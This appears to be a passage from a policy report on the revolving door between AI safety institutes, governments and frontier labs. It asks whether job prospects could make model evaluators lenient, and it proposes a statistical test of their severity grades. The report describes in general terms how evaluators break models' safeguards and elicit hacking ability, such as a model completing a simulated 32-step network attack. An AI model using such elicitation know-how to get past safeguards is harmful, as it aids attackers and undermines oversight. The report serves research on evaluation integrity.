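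"Revolving Doors on Wall Street" found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other firms they covered. Market measures of credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. Inflation limited to the future employer is hard to explain by general leniency or by analysts making less effort before they leave. As with the patent examiners, though, the analysts could have sincerely come to think more highly of the company, which could explain both the leniency and the move.

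The study covers only people who joined a firm they had rated, so it provides evidence about *b* but little about how accuracy affects an analyst's chances at other employers. Kempf's *The job rating game* (2020) looked at both. She linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings, issued between 2000 and 2009, of securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages and student loans. An earlier draft (Kempf, 2017) describes the method in detail.

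Kempf measured an analyst's inaccuracy as the gap between the analyst's initial rating of a security and its rating three years later, on a 21-notch scale. A separate team at Moody's made the later changes, so analysts couldn't protect their own records. Kempf compared analysts who had rated the same type of security in the same half-year, and controlled for deal features that might make some securities harder to rate. Ratings changed by an average of 2.7 notches, but at least half didn't change.

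Of the 245 analysts, 66 went straight from Moody's to a prestigious investment bank. In any half-year, the average chance that an analyst would soon make that move was about 7%. For an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than her colleagues, the chance was 5.5 percentage points higher, an increase of 78%. Kempf found a similar pattern using actual losses on the securities instead of Moody's own adjustments, although those results were less certain over three years than over five.

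To measure favouritism, Kempf checked whether Moody's analysts had rated a deal more generously than its main competitors, S&P and Fitch. Generosity didn't improve an analyst's general chances of a banking job. It did improve her chances of being hired by the bank that had arranged the deal, but only until the end of the following half-year. Even there, accuracy had about four times the effect of generosity (12.1% versus 3.0%, in standardised units).

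Kempf concludes that the incentive to be accurate outweighs the incentive to do favours. But the comparison may understate the temptation to do favours, because the accuracy measure covers all the analyst's deals of that type in the half-year, while the generosity measure covers a single deal. Becoming one standard deviation more accurate across all those deals takes much more work than adding a notch to one rating.

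Kempf also points out that only 14 of the 66 analysts joined a bank whose deals they had rated in their last year at Moody's, so they were almost four times as likely to join one whose deals they hadn't. She takes this as evidence that banks don't mainly hire to reward favours, but it may reflect how many banks there were. An analyst who had dealt with four of 20 banks in the past year and then joined one of the 20 at random would be four times as likely to join one of the other 16.

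An analyst can also be more accurate than their colleagues and still be far too lenient. Many ratings of mortgage securities from this period turned out to be disastrously generous. Kempf compares analysts within Moody's, so a fault in the agency's methods or business model would affect all of them and would not show up in the comparison.

### Did the prospect of a job make analysts work harder?

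The study of SEC lawyers couldn't separate effort from ability. Kempf separates them better by following the same analysts as their chances of getting a banking job changed.

In the draft, she looked at 18 occasions when an investment bank first entered the market for a type of security. Each entry improved the job prospects of analysts who rated that type, but not of those who rated other types. The two groups performed similarly before the bank entered, but afterwards the analysts with better prospects became about one notch more accurate than the others. The improvement came from the analysts whose age, education and background made them most likely to move into banking.

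The final version uses variation from sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and from the departure of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. Kempf estimates from this variation that a one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of a banking job made ratings 38 to 44% more accurate. This is much stronger evidence of effort than a comparison of leavers with stayers.

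Kempf's theory also implies that this incentive is strongest when an analyst has about an even chance of a job, because extra work is then most likely to decide whether they're hired. If banks hired nearly everyone, or nearly no one, an analyst's performance would seldom change the outcome. So *a* isn't fixed, and a very strong job market could make it smaller.

The analysts' current employer also rewarded both skill and goodwill. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts of corporate debt, but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Accurate analysts who weren't too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. Barring analysts from outside jobs would therefore leave some of the pressure to rate generously.

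### Which differences are real?

The main studies of conduct before departure differ in what they measured as well as in whom they studied.

| Study | Next employer | Who could see the decisions | Outcome measured | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | Mostly law firms that file patents | The firm concerned saw the examiner's name on every letter | Patents granted, their breadth and later citations | More lenient with future employers and their neighbours |
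| deHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Law firms, some of them specialists in SEC defence | Court cases were public, dropped investigations were not | Damages, criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives | Tougher, mainly among those who joined specialist firms |
| Lucca and colleagues, bank regulators | Any private employer | Ratings were confidential | Job moves when enforcement was intense | More departures, with no direct evidence on leniency |
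| Cornaggia and colleagues, rating analysts | Companies they had rated | Ratings were public | Generosity compared with other agencies | More lenient with future employers only |
| Kempf, rating analysts | Investment banks | Ratings were public and usually named the analyst | Accuracy, and generosity compared with other agencies | More accurate overall, with some favour to banks that hired soon afterwards |

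The sharpest disagreement in the literature, between the patent and SEC studies, arises largely because they could measure different things. Only the patent study could test for favours to a future employer, while the SEC study measured general toughness. Kempf noticed the same division across a wider group of studies. Studies of an official's dealings with her next employer tend to find capture, while studies of her work as a whole tend to find that the revolving door does some good. The US Department of Agriculture also fits this pattern, since it gave faster approvals to companies that were about to hire one of its officials.

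Measurement doesn't fully explain the difference, because patent examiners who left were also slightly more generous than their colleagues to applicants in general, while SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms were tougher than theirs. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a defence firm can see from the court record that a lawyer wins hard cases, a skill the firm sells. A patent firm may learn little from an examiner's rejections of other firms' applications, even if it looks for them. A selection effect could also explain some of the difference.

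The formula is more useful for explaining differences within a single study. The SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms had more to gain from a tough record (a larger *a*), and patent examiners had more to lose by annoying a firm that was hiring (a larger *b*). The examiners' leniency towards firms near their next employer makes sense if each was considering only a few firms in one place (a small *N*).

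The bank study didn't measure supervisors' decisions, so it doesn't support either side. The other studies judge excessive harshness differently, as toughness in an SEC lawyer but as inaccuracy in a rating analyst. Some of the apparent conflict between toughness in one study and leniency in another may therefore disappear once someone can measure which decisions were right.

Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for a government agency, so it is easy to make the formula fit any result after the fact. Patent examiners are hard to fit because there are many patent law firms, and their number alone implies that strictness should have been rewarded. The formula fits only if examiners considered few of those firms or if the other firms took no notice of their work. The results on location support the first explanation, but no study has tested the second. A fairer test would estimate how many potential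 employers an official has, and what each can see of her work, before looking at how she treated them.

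## Who has moved between institutes, governments and labs

Most of the officials who make news by joining AI companies were White House advisers or defence officials, who set policy for the whole industry or bought from it but never tested a model. Institute leaders are closer to the labs, since they negotiate access to models and choose what their staff work on. Far less is public about where evaluators and scientists go. The studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers apply most directly to them, because they may have to judge one company's product at a time.

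### Scientists and evaluators

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute as a research director in December 2023. He started work in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives two main reasons for the move: he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. Working on safety inside a lab had also made him uneasy, because the work can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. All but one of the many people he asked for advice favoured the institute. He wrote the piece for the institute's website to encourage other researchers to apply, so he had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks.

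In *Reflections on AISI*, his account of leaving in 2026, Irving recalls that in his first few days he advised on the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. Both of his former employers signed them. An SEC accountant who reviews her old firm's clients is in a similar position. Nothing suggests that Irving weakened the wording, and few people outside the labs knew the subject as well as he did.

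Irving also says that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research worth doing needed a lab's access and scale. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". Similar blind spots could explain why SEC accountants missed errors in the accounts of their old firms' clients. But Irving's mistake was about which research to pursue, and he doesn't say it affected how he judged any company's model.

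He left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He will continue to advise the institute. He has left government without joining a lab, although his new organisation may well want access to the labs' models.

Paul Christiano reached the American institute less directly. He ran a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Anyone who checked only his previous employer would miss the connection to OpenAI. But that connection may matter less after three years elsewhere, since SEC accountants who had held other jobs in between showed less of the bias.

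Irving and Christiano were well-known senior researchers, but most evaluators are not, and their moves rarely make the news. The AI Security Institute says that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not how many. Security vetting may limit recruitment from American labs. According to the institute, a standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually ten. Not every role needs clearance, but a researcher arriving from San Francisco might have to wait years before doing the most sensitive work.

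Neither institute appears to have published a count of technical staff who left for labs, and no outside researcher seems to have made one, so we can't conclude that such moves are rare. A researcher could collect CVs from professional networking sites, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators, and record each person's role at the institute and next employer. The group would be small. If 20 of the British institute's 100 or so technical staff left in a year and a quarter of them joined labs, there would be five people to study.

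### Institute leaders

The moves of institute leaders are much better documented.

| Leader | Earlier work | Position at the institute | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director, US, 2024–2025 | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Chosen as director, US, April 2026 | Lost the post within days |
| Chris Fall | Government science administrator | Director, US, April–July 2026 | Resigned, for reasons not made public |
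| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | Interim director, UK, until 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Governance work at OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK, until September 2026 | Vice-chair of the institute and part-time fellow at Stanford |

Only Kelly is on record as moving from one of these posts to a lab. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, her official biography, confirms that she ran the American institute. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile from a nonprofit that hosts policy conferences, lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. While she was director, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025).

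OpenAI also made an agreement with the institute, which wanted early access to models, so Anthropic's agreement does not by itself show that Kelly favoured the company that later hired her. If she had, Anthropic might have received easier terms than OpenAI, such as fewer tests or more control over what the institute published, but nobody appears to have compared the terms. Kelly also left about two weeks after President Trump took office, when an official appointed under President Biden had reason to look for other work anyway.

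The British leaders have mostly stayed in or near government. Jade Leung decided to give up her full-time posts, which included advising the prime minister on AI, because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a think tank. Beaumont's successor is Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who helped set up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* notes that he had also founded a technology company, Look After My Bills. He therefore has a background in business, but not in a frontier lab.

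### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to lead its AI centre, then called CAISI, and within days gave the job to Fall. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but Mitchell later corrected it. The Washington Post reported that he had been in the job for four days, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, also describes him as having held the post and lost it "within days".

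The reason is less certain. The Post's unnamed sources said that the White House pushed Burns out. According to MeriTalk's summary of the report, it did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department has not confirmed this. An official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. NDTV later repeated the Anthropic explanation but attributed it to reports from the time, so it isn't independent confirmation.

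The explanation is plausible because Anthropic and the administration were in open conflict. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Still, it is odd that the White House would discover the connection so late, since Anthropic was Burns's most recent employer. The Commerce Department may have chosen him without consulting the White House, but no official has said so.

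If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because of where he had worked, not anything he did in office. He had also worked at OpenAI, but none of these accounts suggests that this counted against him. Critics of the revolving door usually worry that officials will be too lenient with a former employer. After the Burns case, an official who came from Anthropic might instead have reason to be conspicuously hard on the company, to avoid looking disloyal to the administration. An American evaluator might also hesitate to take a job at Anthropic if it could prevent a return to government.

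Fall had spent much of his career running government research programmes, including the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned after about three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has led the centre temporarily since then.

The centre's staff could face pressure from the White House as well as from former and future employers. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the government to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. If findings did become gentler, an outsider might wrongly attribute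 the change to the evaluators' job prospects.

### Political advisers and other officials

Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reported in August 2025 that he was leaving, shortly after the administration published its AI Action Plan. He went to a think tank and was due to join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 as head of Strategic Futures, a new team that works on policy on catastrophic risks, effects on jobs, and relations between labs and governments.

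In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball says he had been thinking for a few months about joining a lab when OpenAI approached him. He expects labs to make many of the most important decisions about governing AI, and felt he couldn't develop his ideas further from outside. His condition for taking the job was that he could keep publishing his own views without OpenAI's approval. He told Axios that he also chose OpenAI in particular because many recent breakthroughs had happened there (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

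Ball may have found OpenAI attractive as an employer while he was still in government, but it would be hard to tell whether he favoured the company. National AI policy affects all the labs, and an adviser who opposes strict rules might be trying to please a future employer or might just believe that strict rules are a mistake. Ball has published his opinions at length, so a researcher could at least check whether they changed as the job approached.

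Much larger numbers come from the Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. Beaty (2026) published the group's list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, in August and updated it in September. The group's newsletter about the list, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts more than 100 former senior officials who joined the AI industry, including 22 hired by OpenAI, 14 by Anthropic and 9 by Meta. It also counts three hires by the data company Palantir but describes only two.

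These four companies account for 48 people, fewer than half of those on the list. The group defines the industry broadly, so its total includes people who joined chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying organisations, consultancies and venture capital firms as well as frontier labs.

The officials described in the newsletter mostly worked on security, diplomacy or industrial policy. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that supports chip manufacturing, and others had worked in defence. Anthropic hired Joel Meyer from the Department of Homeland Security to lead its work with civilian federal agencies. The closest comparison is with Emery and Faccio's study of government contracts, since companies may hire former officials to help sell to the departments they left. The Revolving Door Project doesn't compare the contracts these companies won before and after the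 hires. The newsletter also doesn't describe anyone who tested models for the American institute.

The list also can't show how likely officials were to join AI companies, because it leaves out everyone who did something else. Most senior political appointees had to leave in January 2025, when Trump replaced Biden. They needed new jobs while the AI industry was growing quickly, so a fair number would probably have joined it even if no company cared about their connections. The group also has a political aim, which is to get a future Democratic administration to keep people from the AI industry out of senior posts.

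Companies recruit Republicans too. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He had almost no chance to do Anthropic favours in that post, because the company was founded in 2021, the year Trump's first term ended. His experience and contacts could still be useful to it.

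The value of contacts depends on who is in power. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. Her sources were two unnamed people familiar with the situation. The company came close to hiring a Republican as its head of government relations, but promoted an existing employee instead.

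Political advisers also join and leave government for reasons unrelated to AI companies. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that David Sacks had left his White House post for a presidential advisory council, and that two other technology policy officials planned to leave. In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak and the former government adviser Matt Clifford also count as politicians and advisers rather than evaluators.

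These moves reveal little about how evaluators behave. An adviser's decisions usually affect many companies and involve many other people, so researchers can't easily compare how the adviser treated a future employer and its rivals. An evaluator may test several labs' models with similar methods, which makes that comparison possible in principle. Labs also want different things from the two groups. An adviser's contacts may be worth little after an election, but an evaluator who knows how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to a lab whichever party governs.

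### What an evaluator could earn at a lab

The British institute's advertised salaries for technical staff consist of base pay and a "technical talent allowance", a civil service term for what is ordinary pay. The maximum for staff below the senior leaders is £145,000, or about $195,000.

The gap between the institute's maximum pay and the multimillion-dollar packages that many of them gave up depends on whether those packages were annual or covered several years. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times the institute's maximum, while $2 million over four years would be $500,000 a year, or about two and a half times the maximum. Staff at either institute are also unlikely to face one standard offer, since a lab might pay a well-known research leader far more than a junior evaluator.

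Much of a lab's offer may be equity (shares or rights to shares), which employees usually get to keep only after staying long enough for it to vest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over concerns about AI safety, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation.

Equity can also make it expensive to stay at an institute. Suppose a lab offers an evaluator $2 million in shares, and the share price doubles over the next year. If she accepts immediately, her shares will be worth $4 million once they have all vested. If she waits a year to finish her work and the lab again offers $2 million, she gets half as many shares. She has a reason to leave quickly, but not necessarily to go easy on the lab, unless she thinks leniency would improve her chances of an offer.

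People who move from labs to institutes may have a more direct conflict of interest. A researcher who leaves a lab after some of her equity has vested may still own shares when she joins an institute. A damaging evaluation of her old employer's model could cost her money even if she never intends to work there again, and a bad result for a competitor might make her shares more valuable. Neither institute appears to publish how many of its staff own shares in the labs whose models they test.

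## How far the findings apply to AI evaluators

An evaluator at an AI safety institute can't fine a lab or refuse it a licence, so she can't do it a favour as simple as granting a weak patent. But she may influence what the institute tests, how hard it looks for dangerous behaviour, how serious it judges a flaw to be, how it words the report, and whether and when it publishes. She could be lenient on any of these, although managers make some of the choices. Outsiders see few of these choices.

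### Where an evaluator could be lenient

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't test every model for every danger. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that staff pick models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and concentrate on risks such as hacking and chemical and biological weapons. They had found that a model's performance can vary greatly between types of hacking task, so a poor result on one type doesn't show that the model is harmless. An evaluator who wanted to help a lab could choose tasks that the lab's model was likely to fail.

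An evaluator could also favour a developer by ending her search for a model's capabilities early. To find out what a model can do at its best, testers reword their questions, give the model software tools, train it further or break its safeguards, a process they call elicitation. In 2024 AISI planned three levels of testing: automated tests lasting a few days, a week or two of searching by hand if a result was worrying, and several weeks of work by experts for the most serious cases. Someone has to decide whether an early result is worrying enough to continue. AISI's staff said they were a long way from finding everything a determined attacker could, so an evaluator who stopped early as a favour would look much like one who ran out of time.

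Some tests leave graders less discretion than others. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text, and it either succeeds or fails. For open-ended answers, AISI uses human experts or another AI model that follows an expert's marking scheme. Someone then has to decide how dangerous a score is. AISI was working on thresholds, fixed in advance, for results that would indicate a severe risk. Without them, two honest evaluators could disagree about how much the same score matters.

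An evaluator could also show her skill by finding a flaw, then describe it as minor in her report, like the academic referee in Tabakovic and Wollmann's Cato Institute brief.

AISI also keeps many results private. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, aimed to publish only "a select portion" of them, and kept its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* at one point counted only two detailed published evaluations, although AISI had tested 22 models, which it didn't name. AISI's first report on trends covered more than 30 models but gave only aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from comparing how AISI treated each lab.

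AISI limits this discretion by having staff write and review a draft report before they get access to a model. The draft sets out the methods, the scoring and the kind of headline claims they expect to make, which makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. But it can't settle the final prompts and settings in advance, because testers have to adapt them to the model. Testers therefore keep most of their discretion over how hard to search.

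### What a published evaluation shows

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports its tests of a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of the model's hacking ability. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

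Readers can see the general nature of the tasks, the number of attempts, the other models' results and the limit on each attempt, which was 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). AISI says that Mythos was still improving as it approached this limit, so the search stopped before the model had reached its best. Readers can't see the exact prompts, any tests that AISI ran and left out, or whether Anthropic commented on a draft. AISI also gave no overall severity grade that an outsider could check.

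AISI's wording shows how much discretion evaluators have in describing their results. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It couldn't say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An evaluator who wanted to play down the danger could have written that Mythos failed in seven of ten attempts, which is equally accurate. Readers can judge the emphasis only because AISI published the figures.

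The choice of version and test date also affected the result. Mythos couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network attack in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The two reports could therefore reach different conclusions without either being lenient.

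It isn't always obvious which result a lab would prefer, because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can be good publicity for its technology. Anthropic, for example, had already said that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, and AISI's results supported the claim. Favouritism would be easier to recognise in tests of safeguards, because a lab would almost always want the public to hear that its safeguards had held.

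### Comparing evaluators with other officials

The officials in the main studies had more formal power than evaluators, and the firms they oversaw could not simply opt out.

| | Patent examiner | SEC trial lawyer | Bank supervisor | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the firm | Grants or refuses a patent | Sues and negotiates settlements | Gives ratings that can lead to public orders | Reports findings but can't enforce anything |
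| Who makes the decision | One person, usually with a light check | A team, with several levels of review | A team | A team, with review of its plans |
| How cases arrive | Almost at random within a unit | Unknown | Often from the same bank for years | Mostly from labs that agree to share models |
| What outsiders can see | Most decisions | Court cases but not dropped investigations | Severe orders but not ratings | Selected results |
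| Likely next employers | Patent law firms | Law firms that defend companies | Banks and consultancies | A few frontier labs, other AI companies and nonprofits |

An evaluator's working conditions most resemble a bank supervisor's, because both work in teams, deal with the same companies repeatedly and keep most of their judgements confidential. But the main study of bank supervisors tracked their careers, not their decisions, so it provides little evidence about leniency. The patent study has much better evidence, but patent examiners decide cases almost alone, so its estimates can't be applied directly to evaluators.

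DeHaan and colleagues supposed that a defence firm can admire a securities lawyer who was tough on other firms' clients, but an AI lab may have to decide whether to hire an evaluator who was tough on the lab itself. The lab can also benefit from her toughness, because it can fix a flaw that she reports in private before anyone exploits it. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

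An evaluator who wants a job at a lab therefore has good reason to search hard and tell the lab everything she finds, but less reason to want the findings published in blunt language. If job prospects do make evaluators lenient, the effect is more likely to appear in the wording and publication of results than in the testing. This is an inference from the labs' interests, and no study has tested it.

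### Reasons for concern

Only a few labs offer an evaluator the same work for much higher pay, so she could lose a large share of her job prospects by offending one. The lab is likely to know who did the evaluation, because AISI wants regular technical discussions with a lab's own testers before and during the work. Other labs may never learn how rigorous she was. Under the simple formula for job offers, the small number of employers and the privacy of the results both favour leniency.

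The possible reward is also unusually large. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, before accounting for any new shares issued. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Selling existing shares doesn't remove an evaluator's hope of being given shares later.

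Frequent contact with labs might soften an evaluator's judgement even if she never wants a job at one. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in September 2026 that the institute was in "daily conversation" with its industry partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. ProMarket describes a similar risk at the SEC, whose lawyers constantly deal with defence lawyers but rarely meet lawyers who sue on behalf of investors, and may come to share the defence side's opinions. Evaluators hear regularly from a lab's engineers, and probably much less often from people a dangerous model might harm.

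There is good evidence for the conditions, including the private results, the rising share values and the regular contact, but no direct evidence that they have made any evaluator lenient. That part of the argument relies on an analogy with patent examiners and rating analysts, whose work differs from evaluators' in important ways.

### Reasons to doubt it

Labs need people who can find flaws in their models, so an evaluator who never finds any has little to offer them. Kempf's study of rating analysts supports this reasoning, since accurate ratings improved an analyst's chances of a banking job more than generous ratings did. Nobody has shown that labs choose former institute staff this way, although it seems likely for technical jobs.

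The New York Times reported that AISI staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and Raconteur reported more than 62,000 harmful behaviours from 1.8 million attempts. This is good evidence against general leniency, but it doesn't rule out favouritism towards one lab. Patent examiners also turned down many applications from their future employers, and researchers found the favouritism only when they compared grant rates.

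Teamwork also offers some protection, because a lenient evaluator would have to persuade her colleagues or escape their notice. But bank examiners at the Fed work in teams too, and some were still consistently tougher than others. AISI restricts information about each test to a list of named people, which protects the labs' secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to notice a lenient judgement. Several members of a team might also hope to join the same lab.

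Many AISI staff turned down higher pay, which is evidence about the kind of people the institute attracts. Neither the patent study nor the SEC study has comparable evidence. But some staff described the job to the Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Someone who has refused a lab's offer once might accept another a few years later, when the shares are worth more or the mission seems less urgent.

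### Access and government pressure

A mild report may reflect AISI's need for access to a lab's models rather than anyone's job prospects. AISI's staff say that good testing requires enough time, a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the results of the lab's own tests. A lab that dislikes AISI's findings can stop sharing its models. It could also retaliate less openly, by keeping its agreement with AISI but allowing less time for testing or providing a more restricted version.

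Access also helps AISI's reputation. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos. De Zoete later attributed this access to the institute's "trusted relationships", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A manager who wants to protect those relationships might tone down a report even if none of the team's evaluators planned to leave government.

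Governments have their own reasons to want favourable findings. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a press release about AISI's results, calls AI "central to the government's mission of national renewal". This shows that the government has an interest in AI's success, but not that it has interfered with AISI's work.

There is more evidence of intervention in the United States. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking for an explanation in August, according to ABC News. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several recent models listed multiple flaws that AISI had found and none from the American centre. The centre's staff may have found fewer flaws, or they may have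 reported them privately. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether evaluators were lenient or were ordered not to publish.

Each explanation should leave a different pattern in the institute's records.

| Cause of mild reports | Whose judgements would be milder | Towards which labs | When | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job prospects | Mainly people who later join labs | The later employer and others they hoped to join | When those labs are hiring | In first grades and draft wording, as well as the final report |
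| Dependence on access | Leavers and stayers alike, especially managers | Labs most likely to withhold models | When access is in doubt | Mainly when managers edit or publish |
| Government pressure | Leavers and stayers alike | Companies or countries the government favours | After political changes | Mainly in publication and the choice of what to test |

A lab that cooperates closely with an institute might get gentler reports because managers value the access, and it might also hire more of the institute's staff because it knows them well. Staff who moved to the lab would then seem to have favoured their future employer. A researcher could largely avoid this mistake by comparing those staff only with colleagues who judged the same lab in the same period.

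Events in late 2026 could test the access explanation. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first sharing it with AISI. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, as a British official confirmed in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the policy changed in October. However, The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

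If AISI softens reports to protect its access, its drafts on OpenAI and Anthropic should have become milder after September than its drafts on Google, which the reported request did not cover. This comparison would be a weak test because the interruption lasted only a few weeks and affected few models. The request also came from the White House, not from a lab that disliked a report, so it gave AISI's managers little new reason to fear losing access over harsh findings.

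### A test of evaluators' judgements

An institute could use its own records to test whether the prospect of a job at a lab makes evaluators more lenient. Whenever an evaluator got past a model's safeguards, she would grade the severity of the flaw on a fixed scale before any manager edited the report. A second expert would then grade the same evidence without knowing which lab made the model, who graded it first or what the first grade was. After a few years, researchers would compare how often evaluators who had since joined labs gave milder grades than the second expert with how often their colleagues did.

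The second grade matters because leavers may have handled less serious flaws. This grading wouldn't be perfectly blind, since an expert might recognise a model from its writing style. It also couldn't reveal flaws that an evaluator never looked for, so a second team would have to retest some of the models with the same time and access to find them. Researchers could study the wording by comparing the drafts that staff write before testing with the final reports, and asking readers who don't know the lab's name to rate how alarming each version sounds.

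The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose evaluators who stay give a mild grade to 68% of flaws and those who later join labs give one to 78%. The figure of 68% is only an illustration, borrowed from the grant rate that Tabakovic and Wollmann's estimates imply for patents. A simple comparison of the two groups would require

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

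where *n* is the number of independent judgements in each group, *p* is 0.68 and *q* is 0.78. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.1716) / 0.01, or about 305 judgements in each group. If the stayers' rate were 50% instead, the answer would be about 385.

A smaller bias would be much harder to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the inflation that Cornaggia and colleagues found in credit ratings as roughly 10% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings usually vary. Detecting a bias of that size among evaluators would require about 1,500 judgements in each group. The second grades could reduce these numbers if the two graders usually agreed, because comparing their grades would then remove much of the variation between flaws.

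An institute of roughly 100 people could produce 610 judgements if each person made about six, but half of the judgements have to come from people who later join labs. If only five people a year did so, as in the earlier example, each would have to supply 61. Those 61 judgements would not be independent, because a strict person tends to be strict every time.

If the correlation between any two judgements by the same evaluator were 0.1, the 305 judgements from five leavers would be worth only about 44 independent ones. Grading more flaws wouldn't help much, because five people could never provide the equivalent of more than 50. The correlation could easily be higher, given how consistently some of the Fed's examiners differed from their colleagues. Even at 0.1, the test would need around 35 leavers making about 60 judgements each. At five leavers a year that would take seven years, during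 which the models, the tests and the job market would change.

Testing for favouritism towards a particular future employer would need still more data. If an evaluator's judgements were spread evenly over four labs, only a quarter of them would concern the lab that later hired her. Institutes in different countries could pool their records, but they would first have to agree on a severity scale and share confidential findings about the same companies.

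The test would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real 10-point bias among five leavers, even if an institute compared them with 60 colleagues who made as many judgements each. Finding no difference would therefore not show that its staff were impartial.

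## Rules that apply when institute staff leave

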